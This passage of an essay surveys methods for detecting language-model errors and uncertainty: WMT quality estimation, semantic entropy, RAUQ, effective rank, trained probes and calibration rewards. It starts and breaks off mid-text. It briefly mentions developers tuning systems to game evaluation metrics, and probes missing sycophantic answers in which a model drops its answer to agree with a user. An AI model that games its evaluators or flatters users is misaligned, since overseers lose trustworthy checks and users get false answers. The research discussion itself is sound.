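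The passage measure is stricter than AUROC in one respect, because it compares translations of the same source. The source's sentence length and rare words, which were useful features in 2012, are identical for every translation in the comparison, so a program cannot raise its score by detecting that a source is difficult. AUROC usually pools answers to different questions, so a detector can score well by identifying hard questions without assessing the answers.

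### Why the trained programs slipped

The 2025 test differed from the data used to train the older programs. Many of its language pairs were new, and its passages were long and deliberately difficult, while the sentences that Fomicheva and colleagues collected had only 50 to 150 characters. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained programs do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to reproduce the score patterns of their training languages, so they may give a low score to a good translation into a language whose past translations were mostly bad.

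*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports an even worse failure on paragraphs. CometKiwi's rank correlation with human scores was 0.016 for English to Chinese and 0.022 for English to Russian, where 0 means no relation. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did far better.

The WMT organisers also included a trained program that evaluates the translation without using the source. In 2025 it scored 0.572 on systems and 0.494 on passages, slightly above CometKiwi on both, although CometKiwi also uses the source. Differences in training data may explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that CometKiwi gained little on these texts from comparing the translation with the source.

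Developers had meanwhile begun to tune translation systems to get high scores from programs like COMET. When the organisers removed the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET22's agreement with human judgements of the systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. An uncertainty detector could likewise become less reliable if developers trained a language model to score well on it.

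The token-likelihood entry, UvA-MT, came last at ranking translation systems. This result does not directly test the 2020 scores, because UvA-MT used one model's likelihoods to judge translations from many other systems, whereas Fomicheva and colleagues used each system's own probabilities. UvA-MT did much better at finding disasters, meaning translations that people scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, its F1 score (which combines the share of disasters found with the share of flagged translations that were disasters) was 69 per cent. CometKiwi reached 55 per cent and GEMBA-v2 only 29, while a second human rater reached 86. The organisers chose each program's threshold for flagging translations with hindsight, so all the automatic figures are optimistic. Someone who mainly wants to catch the worst outputs might choose a different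 detector from someone who wants an accurate ranking.

### How well the history fits Sutton's pattern

The field has broadly followed the sequence Sutton describes. Designed features gave way to networks that learned their own, and general models that used far more computation are now overtaking those networks. Size also helps among the general models. With the same prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse scored 0.576 on systems in 2025 and the 32-billion version scored 0.732. But how people used a model also mattered. GEMBA-v2, which ran on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, did better on passages than GPT-4.1 did with the organisers' standard prompt.

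The history also fits Rogers's objection, because learning overtook designed features only after people had spent years rating translations for this purpose. Prompted models have reduced but not eliminated the need for ratings. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a WMT26 entry that prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without fine-tuning. To choose the prompt, they tried six main strategies, measured each by AUROC on human ratings from earlier years, dropped the weak ones and refined the rest. This resembles a program search in which people write the candidates. One 2025 entry, MR7.2.1, had already automated part of this work with prompt-optimisation software. It scored below GEMBA-v2 on both measures, although the two used different language models.

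Garland and Berger had no ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. As a substitute, they took 2,000 existing segments and damaged half of them with random omissions, insertions and punctuation errors. They admit that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A detector chosen on such a set could spot random damage and still miss a fluent mistranslation. The organisers also could not obtain human ratings for English to Korean, so they dropped it from the evaluation (WMT, 2026).

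Ratings are also noisy. When Zheng, Li and colleagues had ten annotators score the same 651 translations out of 100, the standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks language models agree with human raters as well as the raters agree with each other. At that point a better detector may not get a better score, because the labels are too noisy to show the improvement. Questions with one checkable answer, such as the date of a treaty, largely avoid this problem, but long answers that mix true and false statements do not.

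Language models may eventually make the labels cheaper. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents an evaluator that marks translation errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. The researchers first had to collect new annotations from human experts to show this.

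## Semantic entropy and other formulas designed by researchers

Hand-engineered formulas avoid much of the labelling that held back translation quality estimation, and semantic entropy is the best argument for them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar designed it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) for models that split their probability between two wordings of the same answer. It measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording.

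### Entropy over meanings

The program first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten. A second, smaller language model then sorts them into groups by meaning. It reads two answers, each together with the question, and predicts whether the first entails the second, which means that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Signed on 4 April 1949" entails "signed in 1949", but the reverse does not hold, so these two would go into separate groups. The last step is to take the entropy over the groups:

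$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the answers that fall in group $c$.

Suppose ten answers about the North Atlantic Treaty fall into groups of six, three and one. Six give 4 April in one wording or another, three give 4 March, and one gives 14 April. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0, even if the model worded them differently. Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats.

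This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three texts and 0.33 over the two meanings.

Sutton's argument should be weakest against the rule that differences in wording alone don't count as uncertainty, because a learning algorithm could hardly improve on that rule and would need examples to discover it.

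Oddly, the formula scores the question rather than the answer. In the treaty example, the uncertainty is 0.90 whether the chatbot showed its user one of the six majority answers or the single answer that differed from all the others.

### The choices inside the formula

The formula's designers had to make a series of decisions. In 2023 they chose DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as the entailment model. They labelled 300 answers by hand to check its grouping, and found it right 92.7 per cent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 per cent on questions about a supplied passage. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) switched to GPT-3.5 for one-sentence answers.

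They also had to set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If it is too low, the ten answers are nearly identical and the entropy carries little information. If it is too high, the model produces many wrong answers to questions it usually gets right. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best. They noted that earlier researchers had used 1.0, which probably made their entropy scores seem less useful than they were. The 2024 team went back to 1.0 and reported that the method was not very sensitive to such details.

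The last step also changed. The 2023 estimate averaged $-\log p(c)$ with equal weight for every group, while the 2024 version rescales the group probabilities to add up to one and weights each group by its probability.

Longer texts required more design work. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Resampling whole sentences did not work, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. So for each claim, the team had a language model write six questions that the claim might answer, and collected three new answers to each question. They computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged the results. They also added rules by hand. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the program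 set the uncertainty to its maximum. Two answers now counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

For the biographies they went back to DeBERTa, because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data. Semantic entropy has no weights fitted to labelled answers, but labels still influenced it through decisions like this one.

### The original experiments

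Kuhn and colleagues tested the formula on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions on supplied passages. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passages, better than ordinary entropy, P(True) and a measure of word overlap between samples. Ten answers to a trivia question had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia, so most of the performance there came from grouping answers by meaning, and the entropy formula added a little.

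The 2024 experiment covered 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions, including biomedicine and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on hidden states did no better than those two. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers didn't have to adapt the formula to new subjects, which is an advantage for a hospital that can't predict what its patients will ask.

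Farquhar and colleagues say the formula detects confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The formula does not detect a common misconception that the model has learned, because all ten samples will repeat it and the entropy will be 0.

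The grouping can also fail, even if the principle that wording doesn't matter has no exceptions. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The entailment model put these in separate groups, so the program flagged a correct answer.

### RAUQ: a formula from a pattern in attention

Generating ten samples takes a lot of computation, so several teams have looked for a signal in a single answer. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, began by looking at plots of attention weights. Each layer of a Transformer has many attention heads, and each head sets its own weights on the earlier tokens. The researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII.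 The reference answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in the 29th layer put a high weight on the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where that weight dropped sharply.

The team then compared the ten best and ten worst answers to a set of questions. The head with the highest average attention to the previous token clearly separated good answers from bad ones, but averaging over all heads hid the difference. Attention to tokens more than two places back hardly differed between good and bad answers.

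They turned this into a formula called RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification). In each layer, the program picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, that head's attention $a_i$ to the previous token, and the previous token's confidence:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}.$$

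The uncertainty for a layer is the average of $-\log c_i$ over the answer. The final score is the highest value among the layers in the middle third of the model. The team used $\alpha = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the attention term vanishes and the formula ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

For example, suppose the answer "4 April 1949" has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If the attention is 0.8 at both later tokens, the confidences are 0.90, 0.68 and 0.59, and the layer's uncertainty is 0.34. If the attention at "April" falls to 0.2, the confidences become 0.90, 0.24 and 0.32, and the uncertainty rises to 0.89. The confidence for the year also falls, although its own probability and attention haven't changed, because it depends on the confidence for the month.

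Vazhentsev and colleagues tried at least a dozen variants of the formula's parts on their twelve test datasets. Dropping the attention term lowered the average PRR on Llama from 0.413 to 0.330, which is worse than plain perplexity. Taking the highest layer instead of the median layer gained 0.001. They also changed $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced token probability with an entropy score for models trained to follow instructions. This was a small search done by hand, like Garland and Berger's choice of a prompt.

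### Effective rank: a formula from geometry

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, took a piece of existing mathematics and applied it to hidden states. Their program samples ten answers, takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer, and sets the ten vectors side by side in a matrix. It then computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

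$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Ten identical vectors give an effective rank of 1, and ten perpendicular vectors of equal length give 10. Two vectors of equal length at an angle of 26 degrees give about 1.6. The designers interpret the result as the number of different meanings among the answers. Since the result doesn't have to be a whole number, the method doesn't require deciding whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same. It also needs no entailment model, but it needs access to the hidden states.

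The formula had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its average lead over semantic entropy across the four datasets was only 0.002 to 0.005 on each of the three models, and another sample of questions might easily reverse it. Semantic entropy did better than the formula on questions about Wikipedia passages for two of the three models.

### One-line formulas in large comparisons

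Wang and colleagues compared their formula with five others, but not with sequence probability or perplexity. Vashurin and colleagues complain that this omission is common, and the 2023 paper on semantic entropy is one of their examples. Their benchmark grew out of *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a Python framework that collected uncertainty methods so that researchers could test them under the same conditions. They concluded that sequence probability is "a very strong and robust baseline across all tasks".

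Vazhentsev and colleagues included it. The table shows the average PRR for five formulas across the twelve datasets, which cover question answering, summarisation and translation. SAR is related to semantic entropy but more elaborate, and weights words and samples by their relevance.

| Formula | Answers needed | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
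| Perplexity | 1 | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |
| SAR | several | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.275 |
| RAUQ | 1 | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |

Both one-line formulas beat semantic entropy on every model. They also take almost no extra time. RAUQ added 0.3 per cent to the running time, and semantic entropy added 450 per cent. RAUQ scored best on every model, but its lead over perplexity ranged from 0.043 on Llama to 0.004 on Qwen. Even the lead on Llama is uncertain, because RAUQ's average there was lower in other tests in the same paper, at 0.388 and 0.395. This was mainly because its score on one set of news summaries fell from 0.45 to below 0.2.

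Some of these datasets are a poor match for semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues designed for free-form answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter and has no paraphrases. But even on trivia, the task it became known for, semantic entropy scored lower than sequence probability on Llama (0.479 against 0.527). It scored higher on arithmetic problems (0.366 against 0.310).

The results fit the idea behind semantic entropy better when they are sorted by output length. Longer answers leave more room for paraphrase, so grouping by meaning has more to correct. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, semantic entropy had a lower PRR than sequence probability on outputs of three to six characters (0.45 against 0.62) but a higher one on outputs of 86 to 138 characters (0.72 against 0.54). On the longest outputs, its PRR was 0.44, still well above that of sequence probability.

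Model size also affects how the formulas rank. Deg, another hand-engineered formula, measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another instead of sorting them into all-or-nothing groups. On question answering with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Deg scored 0.306, sequence probability 0.347 and RAUQ 0.396. With the 70-billion-parameter version, Deg scored highest of the three at 0.380, while sequence probability rose to 0.364 and RAUQ fell to 0.360. The advantage of formulas that need little compute may therefore be partly an effect of testing on small models.

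Ou and colleagues reached a similar ranking in June 2026, even on small models. They averaged seven measures, including calibration, over trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. Deg and a closely related formula came first, followed by sequence probability, which beat every other formula that needs only one answer. On trivia with Qwen3-1.7B, scores were close and semantic entropy was in the middle, with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for perplexity and 0.68 for sequence probability.

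Benchmark results differ most on summarization. On a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, Vashurin and colleagues found that most probability formulas did no better than chance and that agreement between samples worked best. On the same dataset, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.370 for perplexity and only 0.033 for Deg with Llama. The teams used different models, but they also scored summaries differently, which can affect the ranking as much as the formulas themselves do. Vashurin and colleagues compared each summary with a reference summary, while Vazhentsev and colleagues checked it against the source article.

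Simple formulas look best on new kinds of data. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained seven detectors on labelled answers from nine datasets at a time and tested them on a tenth. The best detector averaged a PRR of 0.279, while on the same ten datasets sequence probability averages about 0.37 and perplexity about 0.39. The trained detectors did much better on data like their training data, where the best reached 0.538. The formulas have no fitted parameters, so they can't overfit to one set of questions.

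### Stalled designs and a surviving formula

Sutton predicts that the gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the results for these formulas mostly fit this prediction. Effective rank improved on semantic entropy by at most half a point of AUROC. RAUQ required a study of attention heads, a recurrence and several tuned settings, yet it improved on perplexity, a one-line formula, by at most 0.043 PRR.

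Sequence probability, which the other formulas failed to beat by much, is also a human design, which is awkward for Sutton. But it contains very little human knowledge of errors. Multiplying token probabilities requires no theory of why models go wrong, and almost everything informative in the result comes from the language model, which learned its probabilities by training on enormous amounts of text. I therefore think the success of sequence probability fits Sutton's view better than his opponents'. Deg's improvement on the larger Llama fits his view too, since Deg uses extra computation to generate samples and gained more from a better model than sequence probability did.

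These comparisons cover only half of Sutton's prediction. He expects methods that use more computation to overtake the hand-engineered designs that have stalled, but the trained detectors did so only on familiar data. None of these studies tested whether far more training would close the gap on unfamiliar data.

### Weighted averages of designed scores

If the best formula depends on the length of the answer, the task and the size of the model, an obvious response is to use several at once. Bouchard and Chauhan built their toolkit, UQLM, around this idea. They first convert every score to a confidence between 0 and 1 so that the scores can be added. For semantic entropy with one original answer and $m$ further samples, the conversion is

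$$1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\log(m+1)}.$$

The treaty example has ten answers and an entropy of 0.90, so its confidence is 1 − 0.90/2.30 = 0.61. If the answer's sequence probability is 0.36, giving the entropy-based confidence a weight of 0.6 and the sequence probability a weight of 0.4 produces a combined confidence of 0.51. In practice, the software would fit the weights to the user's graded answers.

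In tests on several question-answering benchmarks, the tuned average usually beat each of its components. Scores based on agreement or token probabilities consistently beat asking a language model to judge the answer, so a user without graded answers could start with one of those scores.

A tuned average belongs to the second of Clune's stages. It has only half a dozen weights to fit, so it needs far fewer graded answers than a probe. But it can only combine signals that someone has already written down, and a plain weighted average uses the same weights for every answer. The results by length suggest that the weights should vary, favoring sequence probability for a one-word answer and agreement between samples for a paragraph. Someone would have to add that rule by hand or fit a more flexible detector that could learn it.

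## Detectors trained on labelled answers and models trained to state their confidence

A more flexible detector needs many answers marked right or wrong. Some researchers train a separate detector on such answers, and others use them to train the language model itself to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. Both approaches apply learning, one of Sutton's two general methods.

### Judging claims without looking anything up

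In the 2025 tests of RAUQ, every trained detector lost to the one-line formulas on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026), a wider test with the same first author, compared 18 methods on three small open models and nine datasets of atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", a detector must score how likely the claim is to be true, using only what the language model computes as it reads the sentence. The detector has no access to the web or to the question or longer text that the claim came from.

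This task differs slightly from estimating a model's uncertainty about its own answer, because a person or another model may have written the claim. Formulas that compare sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, also do not work here, because there is no question to ask again.

The benchmark has about 53,000 claims, and Seleznyov and colleagues also scored their searched formulas on it. Some claims come from language models' answers, including answers about obscure people and places. Others come from human fact-checking in 25 languages, and several datasets contain sentences built from templates. The researchers fitted all but one of the trained detectors on a single dataset, PopQA, which contains Llama's short answers to questions about famous and little-known subjects. The other eight datasets therefore test these detectors out of distribution.

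### How INTRA works

The team's own detector, INTRA (intrinsic truthfulness assessment), starts from the hidden states $h_l(y_i)$ that each layer $l$ computes for each token $y_i$ of the claim. It first merges the hidden states of a layer into one vector, giving some tokens more weight than others:

$$h_l(y) = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\, h_l(y_i), \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top h_l(y_i))}{\sum_k \exp(\theta^\top h_l(y_k))}.$$

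The vector $\theta$ is learned. In the false claim that Moby's album "Go" came out in 1992, the year probably matters more than the word "in", and training can give the year more weight.

A linear classifier then turns each layer's vector into a probability that the claim is true:

$$p_l = \sigma(W^\top h_l(y)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probabilities from different layers may not be on the same scale. One layer might give nearly every claim something between 0.4 and 0.6, while another uses the whole range. INTRA therefore applies quantile normalisation, written $q$, which replaces each probability with a value that depends on its rank among that layer's probabilities. A claim that ranks above 90 per cent of the others gets the same value in either layer.

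Finally, a regression combines the layers:

$$\text{INTRA}(y) = \sum_l \beta_l\, q(p_l) + b.$$

The researchers fitted $\theta$ and $W$ on one part of the PopQA training claims and $\beta_l$ and $b$ on the rest, so they trained the regression on claims they had not used to train the classifiers.

Training determines only those four groups of numbers. People chose the form of the token weighting, the linear classifiers, the normalisation and the split of the data. They also restricted INTRA to the middle third of the model's layers (11 to 22 in Llama), because earlier studies had found the first and last layers less useful.

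That last choice tests whether human knowledge helps a learned detector, and the designers' knowledge helped only on data unlike the training data. On PopQA, the source of the training claims, INTRA's AUROC was 0.895 with all layers and 0.893 with only the middle third. Using only the middle third raised AUROC from 0.737 to 0.791 on CounterFact, one of the template datasets, and raised the average over all nine datasets from 0.763 to 0.777. The regression could have learned to ignore the outer layers, but doing so would not have improved its results on the PopQA claims.

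### Trained detectors against sequence probability

The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.1 8B. SAPLMA probes one middle layer, and MIND probes the hidden states averaged over the tokens. Sheeps weights the tokens as INTRA does, but without INTRA's way of combining layers.

| Claims | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | MIND | Sheeps | INTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (familiar) | 0.782 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.893 |
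| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 0.674 | 0.629 | 0.668 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| UHead (from Mistral's long answers) | 0.699 | 0.635 | 0.645 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Cities (templates) | 0.958 | 0.818 | 0.913 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Common Claims (from GPT-3) | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.750 |
| Companies (templates) | 0.749 | 0.806 | 0.712 | 0.845 | 0.930 |
| CounterFact (templates) | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.727 | 0.791 |
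| Wild Hallucinations (from Llama's long answers) | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.659 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| X-Fact (25 languages) | 0.535 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.570 | 0.571 |
| Average of all nine | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| Average without PopQA | 0.708 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.762 |

(The paper's own summary gives sequence probability an average of 0.709, but its nine scores average 0.716.)

Eight of the nine detectors trained on PopQA beat sequence probability on new PopQA claims. On the other eight datasets, only Sheeps and INTRA had a higher average than sequence probability. INTRA's advantage there comes mostly from the template datasets, which Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect have little value left as tests because so many researchers have designed methods around them. On AVeriTeC and UHead, sequence probability did slightly better than INTRA.

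The ranking also changed with the language model. INTRA averaged 0.728 on Ministral 8B and 0.695 on Phi-4-mini, compared with 0.690 and 0.664 for sequence probability. A much simpler detector, the "mass mean" probe, averaged 0.733 on Phi-4-mini but only 0.587 on Ministral. This probe subtracts the average hidden state of false claims from that of true claims and scores new claims along the resulting direction. Its AUROC on claims about cities was 0.995 on one model and 0.580 on the other.

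Asking the model for a brief explanation and a verdict, with ten worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.720 across the three models. This is close to INTRA's 0.733, and the method needs no training, but it took 250 milliseconds per claim on Ministral, compared with INTRA's 56. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, averaged 0.840 when asked the same question. This result fits Sutton's argument better than any other in the comparison, because a general model using more computation outperformed, on average, every detector built on the small models. On PopQA, where INTRA had the benefit of labelled claims, INTRA on Llama beat GPT-4.1 by 0.893 to 0.847.

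### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

PopQA claims come from short answers, but a chatbot's advice to a patient may run to several paragraphs and be wrong in only one place. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag individual names, dates and citations as the model writes them. (A probe can look for attempts at misuse in much the same way.)

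Claude 4 Sonnet provided the labels by searching the web for each entity in the answers and marking whether it found support. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. The researchers also planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

The basic probe is linear. It scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Early in training, every token of an invented entity counts as an error. Later, training concentrates on the highest-scoring token, because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the language model that let training change the hidden states the probe reads.

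The training data consisted of about 25,000 labelled answers from five models and did not include HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3 70B.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long answers | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
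| MATH | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.15 on LongFact and 0.27 on HealthBench, and it needed no extra samples. Some of this lead may come from the labels. Claude marked both the training answers and the long test answers, so a probe could gain by learning Claude's marking habits, which a formula can't do. On MATH, where problems have known solutions, the linear probe's lead was 0.07. On the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, the linear probe was slightly behind semantic entropy on MATH (0.845 to 0.852) and behind mean token entropy on trivia (0.918 to 0.938). The LoRA probe was still best on both tasks.

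Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, so the team tested whether probes trained only on trivia would work on long text. These probes scored about 0.10 lower there than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia answers the team added to the training data. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. Anyone who wants to monitor long answers therefore has to obtain the more expensive long-answer labels.

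Even the best probes are not reliable enough for use in a hospital. On long text, the LoRA probe caught about 70 per cent of invented entities while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of real ones. When the researchers used the probes to make a model decline risky questions, a meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The probes also miss many errors that involve only real entities, such as recommending an existing drug for a disease it doesn't treat.

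### What probes learn by mistake

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results on unfamiliar data. The study used RAGTruth, a popular set of answers that models wrote from supplied material. Its three tasks are question answering, summarising and turning structured data into prose. Among Llama-2 7B's answers, 86 per cent contained a false statement on the structured-data task, compared with about half on the other two.

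The researchers wrote a rule that flags every answer to RAGTruth's structured-data task and nothing else. It had an AUROC of 0.71, while the best published detector had 0.75. They also trained a probe that identified this task perfectly from the hidden states. A detector can therefore score well on RAGTruth by identifying the prompt's format, without distinguishing true answers from false ones. A simple trained probe reached 0.80 on the whole set but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Its AUROC fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

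*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also describes linear probes that generally failed to transfer between tasks. The exceptions tended to be pairs of tasks whose probes relied on the same parts of the hidden state.

A probe may fail to transfer because the model has no general signal of truth, or because the probe learned a different signal from narrow training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3 70B for each of five kinds of statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained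 on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

This shows that a general signal exists, but not that the combined probe would work on new kinds of statement, because its training data included every kind in the test. The sycophancy result matters for a hospital because patients often say what they think is wrong with them, and a probe trained only on factual statements could miss a false answer that the model gave to match the patient's view.

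Training an adapter to change a model's hidden states seems to help more than reading them with a linear probe, though not reliably. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tried to detect requests to outside software in which a model had made up a missing detail, such as a flight date the user never gave. On Qwen3-4B, the probe's score fell from 0.782 on familiar tasks to 0.616 on new ones, while the adapter's fell only from 0.966 to 0.925. On a second model, the adapter's score fell from 0.926 to 0.649. Semantic entropy did badly throughout, as it does whenever a model repeats the same mistake.

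Obeso's probes kept their accuracy on medical questions, while the RAGTruth probe was no better than guessing on SQuAD. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the most likely one is the variety of the training data. Obeso and colleagues used prompts about science, law, biography and citations, while RAGTruth has three tasks, one of which gave the probe a shortcut. If so, trained detectors need more varied labels at least as much as they need more computation.

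### Teaching a model to grade answers

The alternative is to train the language model itself to judge whether answers are correct. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-2 and Mistral models, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. It compared a probe on frozen hidden states with two versions that used adapters. The best of the three asked the model in words whether the proposed answer was correct, trained it to reply yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

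The frozen probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but only the adapters did well on open-ended ones. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. That is encouraging for a hospital with a small labelling budget, but Sutton also expects hand-built methods to level off like this.

To find out what the model had learned, the team replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones and kept the original grades. The grades now depended only on the questions, so the model could learn which questions are hard but not which answers are wrong. It still did about as well as the frozen probe. The model trained on the real answers did clearly better, so it had learned more than which questions are hard.

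Kapoor and colleagues also found that a Mistral model predicted Llama-2's errors better than Llama-2 did. This suggests that the trained judge doesn't depend on special access to the computation that produced the answer. It also means a company can train an open model to check the answers of a model whose internal values the company can't see.

### A reward for honest confidence

Kapoor's method needs one set of weights for answering and another for judging. A newer approach trains a single model to do both. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no incentive to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the model states a confidence $q$ along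 with its answer, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, the penalty is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ when the answer is right and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ when it is wrong, which averages $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. If it states 1.0, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30. Stating 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average penalty of

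$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$.

With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The reward for correctness removes this incentive. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, and the deliberately wrong one gets 0.

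This doesn't work with every penalty. The logarithmic score also encourages honest confidence, but an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right then gets an average reward of −0.31, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. People still had to design a suitable goal, but they didn't have to specify any signs of a wrong answer.

### Familiar and new tasks

Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on other HotpotQA questions and on six more datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with the ordinary reward and added separate detectors, including a second full-sized language model trained to predict whether that copy's answers were right. Calibration error is in percentage points, and lower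 is better.

| Method | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37 | 46 |
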